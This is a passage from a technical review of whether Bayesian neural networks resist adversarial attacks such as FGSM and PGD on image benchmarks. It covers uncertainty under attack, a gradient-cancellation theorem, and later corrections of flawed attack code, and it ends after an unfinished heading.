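The claim that a Bayesian network's uncertainty remains useful after its accuracy falls comes from several papers published in 2017, a year before Gal and Smith set out what an ideal network would need. Li and Gal attacked dropout networks. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, attacked CNNs that had a more flexible posterior. Bradshaw and colleagues attacked their hybrid of a CNN and a Gaussian process, and Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four Bayesian methods. All four papers plotted results on MNIST as the FGSM perturbation grew.

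| Study | Attacked Bayesian network | MNIST pixel range | Plotted against perturbation size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Gal | Fully connected | 0 to 1 | Accuracy, entropy |
| Louizos and Welling | Small CNN | Not stated | Accuracy, entropy |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Small CNN with a Gaussian process on top | −1 to 1 | Error, log-likelihood, entropy |
| Rawat and colleagues | One small CNN, three fully connected networks | 0 to 1 | Accuracy, entropy, variation ratio, mutual information |

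### Dropout networks

Li and Gal wanted to reduce how much dropout networks underestimate their uncertainty. Standard variational training computes the log-loss of each sampled network and averages the results. Their objective has a parameter α, and at α = 1 it uses the log-loss of the averaged prediction instead. Suppose two sampled networks assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The standard loss, which corresponds to α near 0, is 1.20, while the loss at α = 1 is 0.69. Disagreement adds less to the loss at α = 1, so training does less to make the sampled networks agree.

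Li and Gal attacked each network by lowering the probability of its predicted class, which did not require the true label. The step size ranged from 0 to 0.5 in the maximum norm, and each prediction averaged ten dropout samples. The dropout networks lost accuracy more slowly than a deterministic network of the same architecture, and the one trained with α = 1 lost it most slowly. The difference in entropy was more striking. At a step of 0.2, the deterministic network mislabeled an image that still looked like a 7 with high confidence. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but with high entropy that kept rising with the step size.

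The network in this experiment had three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each, so it was not a CNN. When Li and Gal trained a small CNN on clean MNIST images, the ranking of their methods changed, and α = 0 did better than α = 1 on both accuracy and log-likelihood. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the advantage of α = 1 under attack to carry over to CNNs.

The experiments also included a stronger, targeted attack, which pushed every digit other than 0 towards the class 0 in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps, which can change a pixel by up to 0.4, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain, while the deterministic network confidently classified a 7 as a 0. When a dropout network did become confident in the target class, the image also looked like a 0 to a person. This is arguably the most encouraging result in the paper, because classifying such an image as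 a 0 is hardly a mistake.

The kind of uncertainty that rose is less clear. Li and Gal describe their measure as predictive entropy, but *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) lists it as expected entropy, the part of predictive entropy that excludes disagreement between the sampled networks. Neither measure isolates epistemic uncertainty, which is the subject of Li and Gal's conclusion.

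### A more flexible posterior

Louizos and Welling attacked LeNet, an early CNN with two convolutional layers. They considered mean-field inference too restrictive because it treats the weights as independent. They instead gave all the weights leaving one input unit, or belonging to one convolutional filter, a shared random multiplier, so that those weights vary together. The distribution of the multipliers comes from a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. They averaged each prediction over 100 samples from the posterior.

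On MNIST, the flow network's accuracy fell almost immediately to near chance as ε grew, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. A dropout version of the same CNN kept more of its accuracy, but it gave its top class an average probability above 0.7. Louizos and Welling preferred the flow network because it was at least uncertain when its accuracy was low.

The flow network's accuracy dropped to chance at the first small perturbation, which is not graceful degradation in the everyday sense, although an operator who rejected high-entropy answers would catch nearly all of its mistakes. The experiment also had no random-noise control, so it is unclear whether any small disturbance would flatten the network's predictions. Noise alone changed many of the labels of Gal and Smith's HMC network. Accuracy near chance also suggests that the attack could have lowered accuracy further, because when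 all ten probabilities are nearly equal, a slightly larger push is enough to make almost every answer wrong.

Li and Gal found dropout very uncertain under attack, while Louizos and Welling found it overconfident. The two papers used different architectures and compared dropout with different baselines. Li and Gal used a deterministic network, which is about the most overconfident baseline available, while Louizos and Welling used a network with nearly uniform predictions. For a single image, a top probability of 0.7 means an entropy between 0.61 and 1.27, depending on how the other 0.3 is spread. That range is far from both zero and the maximum of 2.30, so either description could fit.

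*Bayesian Hypernetworks* (2017) summarises both papers as showing that uncertainty increases with the perturbation and then drops. We would expect this pattern from the two-class example, but it differs from what Li and Gal wrote about their dropout networks. The hypernetwork method trains one network to generate random weights for another. In the paper's FGSM test, two measures of epistemic uncertainty rose strongly for the generated networks but not for dropout.

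In *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (2018), Ritter, Botev and Barber found some support for the idea that a better posterior approximation helps. A full Laplace approximation needs a curvature value for every pair of weights, which is 250 billion values for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs. Their method replaces these with two smaller matrices per layer, one sized by the inputs and one by the outputs, which together hold 1.25 million values for the same layer. They report that it gave better uncertainty on unfamiliar data, and more robustness to "simple adversarial attacks", than dropout or a cruder Laplace approximation. These results compare Bayesian approximations with one another, so they don't show whether uncertainty holds up better than accuracy. They also applied the method to a large CNN, but their aim there was to show that it scales.

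### Log-likelihood in the Gaussian process hybrid

Bradshaw and colleagues were the only one of these groups to plot log-likelihood under attack. They mainly compared a small CNN with a hybrid that had the same convolutional layers. The two performed almost equally well on clean MNIST images. The CNN had an error rate of 1.0% and an NLL of 0.039, and the hybrid had an error rate of 0.7% and an NLL of 0.038.

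Under attacks computed from each network's own gradients, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly than the ordinary CNN's. The researchers were rightly suspicious of this result. In a Gaussian process classifier with their kernel, each class has roughly its own region of high confidence, surrounded by low confidence. FGSM picks one direction at the start, and the quickest way to lower the true class's probability is to leave that class's region. That direction need not lead to another class's region. When it doesn't, the true class's probability falls but no other class overtakes it, so the classification stays correct. An attack that chose its direction better might succeed easily.

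The researchers also tested the hybrid on adversarial images computed to fool the small CNN. These images caused more errors than those computed against the hybrid itself, although attacks transferred from another model are usually weaker than direct ones. The hybrid's error curve under its own attack must therefore overstate its robustness.

In this transfer test, the hybrid still had a lower error and a better log-likelihood than the small CNN, but the comparison was unfair because the attack targeted the small CNN. A deeper ordinary CNN, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, is a better benchmark because it was also tested on images made to attack the small CNN. The hybrid only matched this deeper CNN on error and log-likelihood, so adding layers could have improved those two measures as much as adding a Gaussian process did.

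The hybrid's entropy rose much faster than the small CNN's and, at large perturbations, approached that of a uniform distribution. Bradshaw and colleagues took this as evidence that the hybrid isn't overconfident in unfamiliar regions.

Their numbers for a related test without an attacker show the pattern more exactly. They trained on MNIST and tested on three other collections of digits, including Semeion, which is also handwritten, and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the NLL.

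| Test images | Small CNN | Small hybrid | Deeper CNN | Deeper hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.0%, 0.04 | 99.3%, 0.04 | 99.6%, 0.02 | 99.4%, 0.04 |
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, 1.13 | 83.1%, 0.82 | 88.9%, 0.46 | 86.7%, 0.86 |
| Semeion | 24.9%, 9.61 | 32.0%, 2.84 | 45.0%, 4.84 | 31.7%, 3.46 |
| SVHN | 30.4%, 4.69 | 27.6%, 2.15 | 37.1%, 2.84 | 23.2%, 2.60 |

On SVHN, the small hybrid was less accurate than the small CNN, but its NLL was less than half as high and slightly better than the 2.30 of a uniform guess. This is the separation between accuracy and log-likelihood that the claim is about, but it appears only where accuracy has collapsed. On ANOMNIST, where most answers were still right, the deeper ordinary CNN had the best NLL by a wide margin.

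Some of the hybrid's advantage comes from its output rule, which limits its NLL to 9.1 on any single image, while the small CNN's average NLL on Semeion is 9.61. Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into an ordinary softmax would set a similar limit, but the comparison did not include such a network.

Bradshaw and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, that changes the network's answer. On 1,000 MNIST images, it always succeeded against the ordinary CNNs but failed 381 times against the hybrid. When it succeeded against the hybrid, its perturbations were on average 0.53 longer than those for the small CNN, or 0.26 longer if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. They used the attack's default settings and cautioned that tuning might make it more effective.

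The hybrid's NLL on the successful attacks was 0.83, slightly worse than the small CNN's 0.72 and the deeper CNN's 0.73. All three are close to 0.69, the lowest NLL that a wrong answer can have, because this attack stops as soon as the wrong class becomes the most probable. Even a deterministic network's predictions look uncertain at that point, so an attack designed to find the smallest change can't show how log-likelihood behaves as the perturbation grows.

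### Attacks compared with random noise

Rawat and colleagues ran the most careful attack of the group. They used the correct Bayesian form of FGSM, with 100 posterior samples for the gradient and another 100 for the prediction. When they averaged the separate gradients instead, the uncertainties behaved similarly.

Only the dropout model was a CNN, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 500 units. The other three models were fully connected, with two hidden layers each. One used mean-field variational inference, and another used a variational method that allows correlations between weights. The third used probabilistic backpropagation, which passes means and variances through the network instead of samples.

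The first experiments measured entropy, mutual information, and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks whose prediction differs from the most common one. If 70 of 100 sampled networks predict a 3, the variation ratio is 0.3. Under attack, accuracy fell rapidly for all four models, and all three measures of uncertainty rose well above their levels on clean images. Perturbations computed on a separate, ordinary CNN had the same effects, so the rise in uncertainty does not depend on the Bayesian networks' own gradients.

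Rawat and colleagues then replaced the attack with Gaussian noise. Accuracy now fell gradually, and dropped markedly only once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, half the pixel range. But uncertainty rose much as it had under attack. They concluded that Bayesian networks treat attacked images as lying away from the training data, and that the networks' uncertainty could be used to detect attacks.

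If uncertainty rises at about the same rate under noise and under attack, but accuracy falls much faster under attack, then uncertainty may reflect how much the image has changed rather than how likely the answer is to be wrong. A small adversarial perturbation would then cause many errors while adding only a little uncertainty. An attacker would also prefer small perturbations because a person might not notice them.

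*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) found a clearer difference between attacks and noise. The experiment measured how much 50 dropout samples varied in a LeNet CNN trained with dropout on MNIST. It used two attacks other than FGSM, one that takes repeated small gradient-sign steps and one that changes a few influential pixels. The distribution of uncertainty on attacked images differed from those on both clean images and images with noise of the same size. So dropout uncertainty probably depends on the attack, and Rawat and colleagues' result for FGSM may not hold for other attacks.

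Rawat and colleagues also plotted the predicted class's probability against mutual information for individual images, instead of averages. At a perturbation size of 0.5, attacked and noisy images formed similar clouds. The network trained with probabilistic backpropagation had been the quickest to become uncertain under attack, even for perturbations too small to see. But it was highly confident about images of pure noise whose pixels had the same means and variances as MNIST's. The dropout CNN gave high class probabilities to noise that also copied the correlations between pixels. A network that quickly becomes uncertain under FGSM can evidently still be confident about other unfamiliar images.

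### From digits to photographs

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Louizos and Welling trained a larger LeNet, with 192 filters in each convolutional layer, on five of the ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. The flow network and the dropout network each misclassified 16% of clean images, compared with 24% for a deterministic network. Under FGSM, every method was overconfident, including the flow network, which had been almost maximally uncertain on MNIST. Louizos and Welling hypothesised that the higher dimension of the images caused this, and called for further investigation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values to MNIST's 784, so by Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument the same ε can shift a unit's output about four times as far.

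Bradshaw and colleagues got a more favourable result from a hybrid built on the deeper CNN, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They excluded every test image that any of their models misclassified before the attack. When they attacked each model with its own gradients, the hybrid's error rose less than the ordinary CNN's, its log-likelihood fell less and its entropy was higher. However, both models were very fragile and failed under small perturbations. The smallest tested was about 1/256, or one brightness level. FGSM was also more effective against the hybrid than it had been on MNIST, perhaps because classes of photographs do not form such distinct clusters.

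On MNIST, the transfer test exposed a problem with the results of attacks that used the hybrid's own gradients. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images computed against either model had little effect on the other, so the test could not independently check the hybrid's advantage there.

The clean CIFAR-10 results also give some reason to doubt that the hybrid's confidence was well calibrated even without an attack. Its error rate was 22.3%, against 23.1% for the ordinary CNN, but its NLL was 1.61 against 1.24. If correct answers add almost nothing to the NLL, the average penalty per mistake was about 7.2 for the hybrid and 5.3 for the CNN. Bradshaw and colleagues attribute the hybrid's higher NLL to confident mistakes. When they learned β, the parameter that sets the minimum probability for each class, during training, it settled at around 0.04. This lowered the NLL to 1.09 and the maximum penalty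 from 9.1 to 5.4. The hybrid with the learned β also did best under attack, as its lower maximum penalty would suggest.

### What the curves leave out

Li and Gal reported log-likelihood only for clean images. For attacked images, Li and Gal, Louizos and Welling, and Rawat and colleagues relied on entropy and related measures, which can look good even when log-likelihood is very poor. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly among the nine wrong classes, its entropy is 2.20, or 96% of the maximum, but its negative log-likelihood is 6.91, three times that of a uniform guess. An attack that lowers only the true class's probability pushes predictions toward this case. An operator who rejects high-entropy answers would still reject this one, but a near-maximal entropy curve does not show that log-likelihood was also good.

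The largest perturbations in these experiments are hard to interpret for another reason. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. FGSM does not do exactly that, but at this size it can remove most of the contrast between the digit and its background. High entropy is then the right response, whether or not an attack caused the damage. The results that matter for security are at perturbation sizes nearer Li and Gal's 0.2, where a person could still read the 7.

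The networks also differed in which weights were uncertain. The hybrid had fixed convolutional filters, and Rawat and colleagues' CNN used dropout only in its dense layer. Only Louizos and Welling's variational networks had a distribution over the filters, and their flow network lost its accuracy almost at once. The 2017 evidence about fully Bayesian CNNs therefore comes from very few networks, and those did badly on photographs.

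Finally, most of the attacks took a single step, and some chose its direction using a noisy estimate of the gradient. According to *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, Li and Gal estimated the gradient from ten samples and Louizos and Welling from one, although Louizos and Welling averaged a hundred samples for their predictions. Their flow network still lost accuracy on MNIST, but the noisy gradient may have kept its entropy higher than a better estimate would have, since a perturbation aimed at one sampled network is less likely to drive all of them towards the same wrong class. Feng and colleagues later re-examined such robustness claims with corrected attacks.

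## Does averaging over the posterior remove the attacker's gradient?

Averaging over the posterior removes the attacker's gradient in an idealised limit, but much of the apparent robustness of the trained networks came from errors in the attack code. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues argued that the gradients of the sampled networks cancel in the posterior average. This would be a much better protection than a noisy gradient estimate, which can make an attack look weak by accident. If the cancellation held for real networks, FGSM and PGD would both fail and accuracy would hardly fall. When Feng and colleagues corrected the errors in the attack code, the robustness those errors had produced disappeared.

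### The argument for cancellation

Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible 28-by-28 images. Carbone and colleagues treat that part as a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the 784 pixels, and call it the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible digit into another, while moving off it gives an image unlike the data. Their theorem also assumes that:

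- the training data are infinite and cover the whole surface;
- the network is overparametrised, with far more weights than it needs to fit the data, and training has run to completion, so every network in the posterior has zero loss on the whole surface;
- the prior is uninformative, for example a very wide Gaussian, so it does not favour some of these networks over others;
- the prediction averages over the exact posterior.

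The loss is zero everywhere on the surface, so it doesn't change as an image moves along the surface. Any remaining gradient must therefore be perpendicular to the surface. If the data filled all 784 dimensions, there would be no perpendicular direction, and the attacker would have no gradient to use.

Training determines a network's output on the data surface but not how the output changes just off it. Suppose a network's gradient v points off the surface. Adding a function that is zero on the surface but reverses this slope gives a second network with gradient −v, and an overparametrised network can represent both. The two fit the data equally well and have equal prior weight, so they have equal posterior weight. Each gradient therefore cancels with its opposite, and the posterior average is zero.

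A two-dimensional example shows the effect on the probabilities. Suppose all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, there are two classes, and every sampled network gives the true class a logit of 2 at the image under attack. Off the line, the logit rises by 20 per unit of x₂ in half of the networks and falls by 20 in the other half. A shift of 0.3 changes the logits to 8 and −4, and the probabilities to 0.9997 and 0.018. Their average is 0.51, so the answer is still right, with an NLL of 0.68. An attacker who used a shift of the same size against just one of these networks would make its answer wrong, with an NLL of 4.02. Larger shifts bring the average closer to one half but never below it, so the ideal network becomes less certain but still gives the right answer.

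One problem with the theorem is that it is stated for the gradient of the loss. The loss can't be negative, so an image with a loss of exactly zero is at a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth loss is zero. This also holds for deterministic networks, which are plainly not robust. Real networks have a small positive loss, and therefore a small gradient whose sign FGSM can use.

### A firmer proof for infinitely wide networks

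*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. Pairing every network with an opposite one does not show that the two kinds have equal weight in the posterior. The new proof relies on the known result that a BNN with independent Gaussian priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. It also assumes that the data surface is a linear subspace, meaning that it is flat and passes through the origin.

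One way to understand the proof is to look at the function's slope in a direction v perpendicular to the subspace. For the kernels the proof covers, this slope is uncorrelated with the function's values on the subspace, because v is perpendicular to every training image. The training data therefore carry no information about the slope. Its posterior distribution is the same as its prior, which is symmetric about zero, so its posterior mean is zero.

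This version is about the slope of the network's output rather than the slope of its loss, so it avoids the problem above. The cancellation off the surface also no longer requires infinite data. But only the average slope vanishes; the slope generally still varies between sampled networks, and each one may still be easy to attack on its own.

The assumption that the data lie on a flat surface is the hardest to accept for images. Some pixels near the corners of MNIST images are always black, and the theorem covers changes to those. An attacker cares more about the pixels around the strokes, where the data are not flat, because a blend of a 3 and a 7 is not usually a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, since with many kernels only nearby training images influence a prediction.

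A test of the theorem used a regression problem with a known surface, a straight line in a plane. For trained networks with one hidden layer, the test measured the average size of the slope at right angles to the line.

| Hidden units | Bayesian network (HMC) | Deterministic network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

The widest Bayesian network had by far the smallest slope, as the theorem predicts. These figures assume observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 0.1, the widest Bayesian network's slope was 0.048, closer to that of the deterministic network. The deterministic slopes also shrank with width, so some of the effect doesn't come from averaging over the posterior.

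### Why a tiny gradient may be enough

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work even if averaging shrinks the gradient by a factor of a million, as long as the signs still carry information.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the prediction averages eleven networks, six with a rising logit and five with a falling one. Averaging cancels 91% of the slope, reducing it from 20 to 1.8. FGSM still shifts x₂ by the full 0.3, which lowers the six networks' probability for the true class to 0.018 and raises that of the other five to 0.9997. The average is 0.46, so the prediction is now narrowly wrong.

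Carbone and colleagues recognized this problem and tested for it. If the leftover signs are only noise, FGSM should lower accuracy no more than randomly moving each pixel up or down by ε. They compared the two on 500 images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, and used 250 posterior samples for each gradient. They also ran PGD with 15 steps. Their main HMC networks were fully connected, while Bortolussi and colleagues list the variational networks as convolutional. The table gives the accuracy after each perturbation.

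| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They concluded that the vanishing gradient had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. But noisy gradient signs would make FGSM about as harmful as random signs, not less harmful. On MNIST with HMC, FGSM left accuracy at 96.0%, roughly the network's accuracy on clean images, while random signs lowered it to 85.0%. PGD, which should be the stronger attack, did less damage than FGSM in three of the four rows.

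The random signs also show that, whatever the HMC network's gradients look like, some allowed perturbation makes it give a wrong answer on at least 15% of the MNIST images. The gradients are useless to the attacker, but the model remains vulnerable to other perturbations, which researchers call gradient masking.

### Three errors in the attack

Feng and colleagues examined the public code and found three problems. The first was numerical. The networks produced very large logits, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Once the true class's logit is more than about 104 above the others, the computed probabilities are exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. This probably explains how random signs could do more damage than FGSM.

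Feng and colleagues got a usable gradient by dividing the logits by 100 while they computed the attack. In a two-class network, this reduces a logit gap of 200 to 2, which gives a probability of 88%. They then tested the resulting images on the network with its original logits.

The code also applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and converts them to probabilities itself, but a BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already passed through a softmax. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a completely certain prediction into 0.23 for the top class and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss then ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas the correct loss starts at zero and has no upper limit.

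The remaining error was to average the sampled networks' separate gradients, which is the weaker form of the Bayesian attack. This makes no difference in the theorem's ideal limit, where all the sampled networks agree everywhere on the surface and so get equal weight in both forms. But trained networks disagree, especially after a few PGD steps have moved the image.

With all three problems fixed, both MNIST networks failed. The PGD columns compare the original 15-step attack with a 40-step one.

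| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the errors. The reported figures are for ε = 0.1, while the appendix to *Attacking Bayes* describes the corrected attack at ε = 0.3, so the larger perturbation must account for some of the drop. A fairer comparison comes from a 2021 paper on certified robustness by Wicker and colleagues, whose code had the same softmax and averaging errors. The paper reported 40% robust accuracy for an HMC network on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1. Feng and colleagues put the figure at around 6% without the errors.

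The HMC network also did much worse than the variational one under the corrected FGSM. The theory suggests it should have done better, since averaging over a more faithful posterior should cancel more of the attacker's gradient.

Feng and colleagues say the theorem doesn't seem to support what happens in experiments, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. Carbone and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that the limit never occurs in practice and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it.

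### The original authors' later figures

The journal version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), went online in April 2024, around the time of the critique, and isn't a reply to it. The Carbone and colleagues code page now directs readers to updated code and experiments. The newer experiments use fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and 50 posterior samples per gradient. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they gave these accuracies:

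| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

These results look more credible than the 2020 ones because PGD now lowers accuracy more than FGSM does in every row. They are also less favourable to variational inference, which was 93.8% accurate under PGD in the earlier table. But the paper still defines the attack by averaging separate gradients, and it no longer includes the random-sign comparison.

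The HMC network was the most robust of the three but also the least accurate on clean images, so it was probably the furthest from meeting the theorem's condition of zero loss on the whole surface. Cancellation may still have helped, but the theorem doesn't obviously explain this network's robustness.

Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network at slightly different images. It was also less effective against Bayesian networks than against deterministic ones. This is better evidence in one respect, because the queries go to the averaged prediction and so avoid the averaging error. But ZOO only works if small changes in the image produce detectable changes in the output. If the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, it detects no change either.

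Other comparisons showed no advantage. Feng and colleagues report that Blaas, in a 2021 thesis, found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and that their own new experiments gave the same result.

### Other results that relied on weak attacks

The averaging error also affects a study of CNNs by Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*. They drew posterior samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that successive sets of weights are approximate samples from the posterior. They compared the sampled ensemble with a deterministic CNN and with a distilled "student", a single CNN trained to reproduce the ensemble's predictions with a fraction of the computation.

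Vadera and colleagues used FGSM and 40-step PGD in the maximum norm, with ε from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, presumably with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The ensemble was much more robust than the deterministic CNN, and adding samples made it more robust still. The student was only slightly better than the deterministic CNN. They concluded that distillation had failed to capture how the posterior behaves away from the training data.

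The attack on the ensemble also averaged the members' separate gradients, on the mistaken assumption that this gives the gradient of the ensemble's loss. This saves memory, since the attacker only has to load one network at a time, but it weakens the attack. The student is a single network, so the attack on it was the standard one. The weaker attack may therefore explain some of the ensemble's advantage over the student, and it could also explain the benefit of adding samples. Without a corrected run, we can't tell how much of either effect would remain.

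Estimating the gradient from several posterior samples is a better approach, and Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) noted in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* that attackers had already succeeded against BNNs this way. Its main drawback is the extra computation, which matters more to a researcher testing many models than to an attacker who needs only one successful image.

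The corrections also affect research on detecting attacked images. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, by Smith and Gal, reported that epistemic uncertainty could help. Smith and Gal tested dropout in ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues re-ran the test at the original perturbation size, 10/255 in the maximum norm, and found the double softmax again, along with two other errors.

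One error was in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch of images during training and stored averages afterwards. The code left it in training mode and processed clean, attacked and noisy images separately, so the batch averages could indicate which group an image came from. The other error affected the noisy images that served as a control. Their pixels ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which destroyed most of the picture. The noisy images looked nearly identical, and the network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them, so it accepted them and rejected the clean and attacked ones. This made the detection curves look far too good.

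After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images was no better than rejecting images at random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Gal and Smith's detection scores of 0.63 and 0.77 on cats and dogs come from a separate paper that Feng and colleagues did not re-examine, so it is unclear whether those scores have the same problems.

Their last case was a 2021 training method by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. The evaluation code computed the gradient on one randomly chosen network instead of the averaged prediction. It also set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, although a step is normally smaller than ε. Each step that large moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. The comparison here uses the same ε before and after. For a fully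 connected network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the corrections lowered accuracy from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under 15-step PGD. At ε = 0.16, where the paper had claimed the largest benefit, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD.

### Rules for a sound evaluation

From these cases, Feng and colleagues drew seven rules for attacking a Bayesian network:

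1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the separate losses.
2. Apply the softmax only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
4. Monitor the gradients during the attack. They should never vanish.
5. Increase ε to see whether the network eventually fails, and check for masked gradients. If it still holds up, attack a deterministic network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
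6. If PGD fails, try a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.
7. Adapt the attack to the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain answers, attack its uncertainty as well as its accuracy.

The fifth rule is probably the simplest check. At ε = 0.5 on 0-to-1 pixels, an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. If a network still appears accurate at this ε, the attack is flawed. Comparing the attack with random signs takes even less computation, and in the 2020 results this comparison had already pointed to the problem.

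## What happens to accuracy and uncertainty when FGSM is computed correctly?

Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks in other researchers' code, then trained and attacked their own Bayesian networks. FGSM, the weakest attack they used, made the networks misclassify most images. The networks were still generally more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, so rejecting uncertain answers removed many of the mistakes. Log-likelihood was much less robust. In a 2025 experiment, a single gradient step made a Bayesian CNN's probabilities far worse than a uniform guess.

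### Accuracy under a correct FGSM

Feng and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer CNN, and a small CNN with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Perturbation sizes are in the maximum norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under FGSM.

| Inference method | MNIST, small CNN, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, small CNN, ε = 0.1 | FashionMNIST, ResNet-18, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 |
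| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | 99.3%, 37.2% | 92.3%, 34.7% | 93.9%, 11.1% | 93.5%, 24.0% |
| HMC | 99.3%, 21.4% | 92.3%, 32.8% | – | – |
| Dropout | 99.4%, 10.2% | 93.0%, 18.5% | 94.3%, 7.6% | 94.1%, 26.5% |
| Mean-field | 99.2%, 2.6% | 92.6%, 14.0% | 94.2%, 16.9% | 94.8%, 37.2% |
| Function-space | 99.3%, 41.9% | 92.6%, 23.9% | 93.6%, 28.2% | 93.5%, 43.9% |

With the small CNN, the deterministic network did better than three of the four Bayesian networks on MNIST and better than all four on FashionMNIST. The mean-field network's 2.6% accuracy on MNIST is well below the 10% that random guessing would give.

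With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, however, all three Bayesian networks kept more accuracy than the deterministic one, and the function-space network kept almost 20 percentage points more. Feng and colleagues conclude that Bayesian and deterministic networks do not differ significantly in robust accuracy, which is a fair summary of the results as a whole but not of these. The advantage only helps against a single-step attack, because 40-step PGD with the same ε lowered the accuracy of all four networks to between 4% and 6%.

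No inference method was consistently the most robust. The function-space network had the highest FGSM accuracy on MNIST with the small CNN, but its accuracy fell to 6.5% with ResNet-18.

The HMC results call for some caution. On MNIST, HMC was clearly worse than the deterministic network, contrary to what the cancellation argument would suggest, but the networks may not have been the same size. Feng and colleagues report about 100,000 parameters for the HMC network, while the small CNN they describe would have more than 400,000. They also report that HMC trained on 10,000 MNIST images reached about 96% accuracy, which doesn't match the 99.3% in the table.

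### Smaller perturbations

The standard values of ε are large enough to fool almost any undefended network, so testing only at those values could miss a Bayesian advantage at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over a range of smaller ε. They also varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training, and plotted the highest and lowest accuracy at each ε.

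At small ε, accuracy depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. If one Bayesian network were compared with one deterministic network at a small ε, either could therefore easily be more accurate.

These curves probably show PGD rather than FGSM. Feng and colleagues say that at the largest ε every model was vulnerable and the settings hardly mattered, but FGSM accuracy on MNIST at that ε still ranged from 2.6% to 41.9%. If the curves do show PGD, it is less certain how FGSM accuracy behaves at small ε.

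### Two favourable comparisons from 2021

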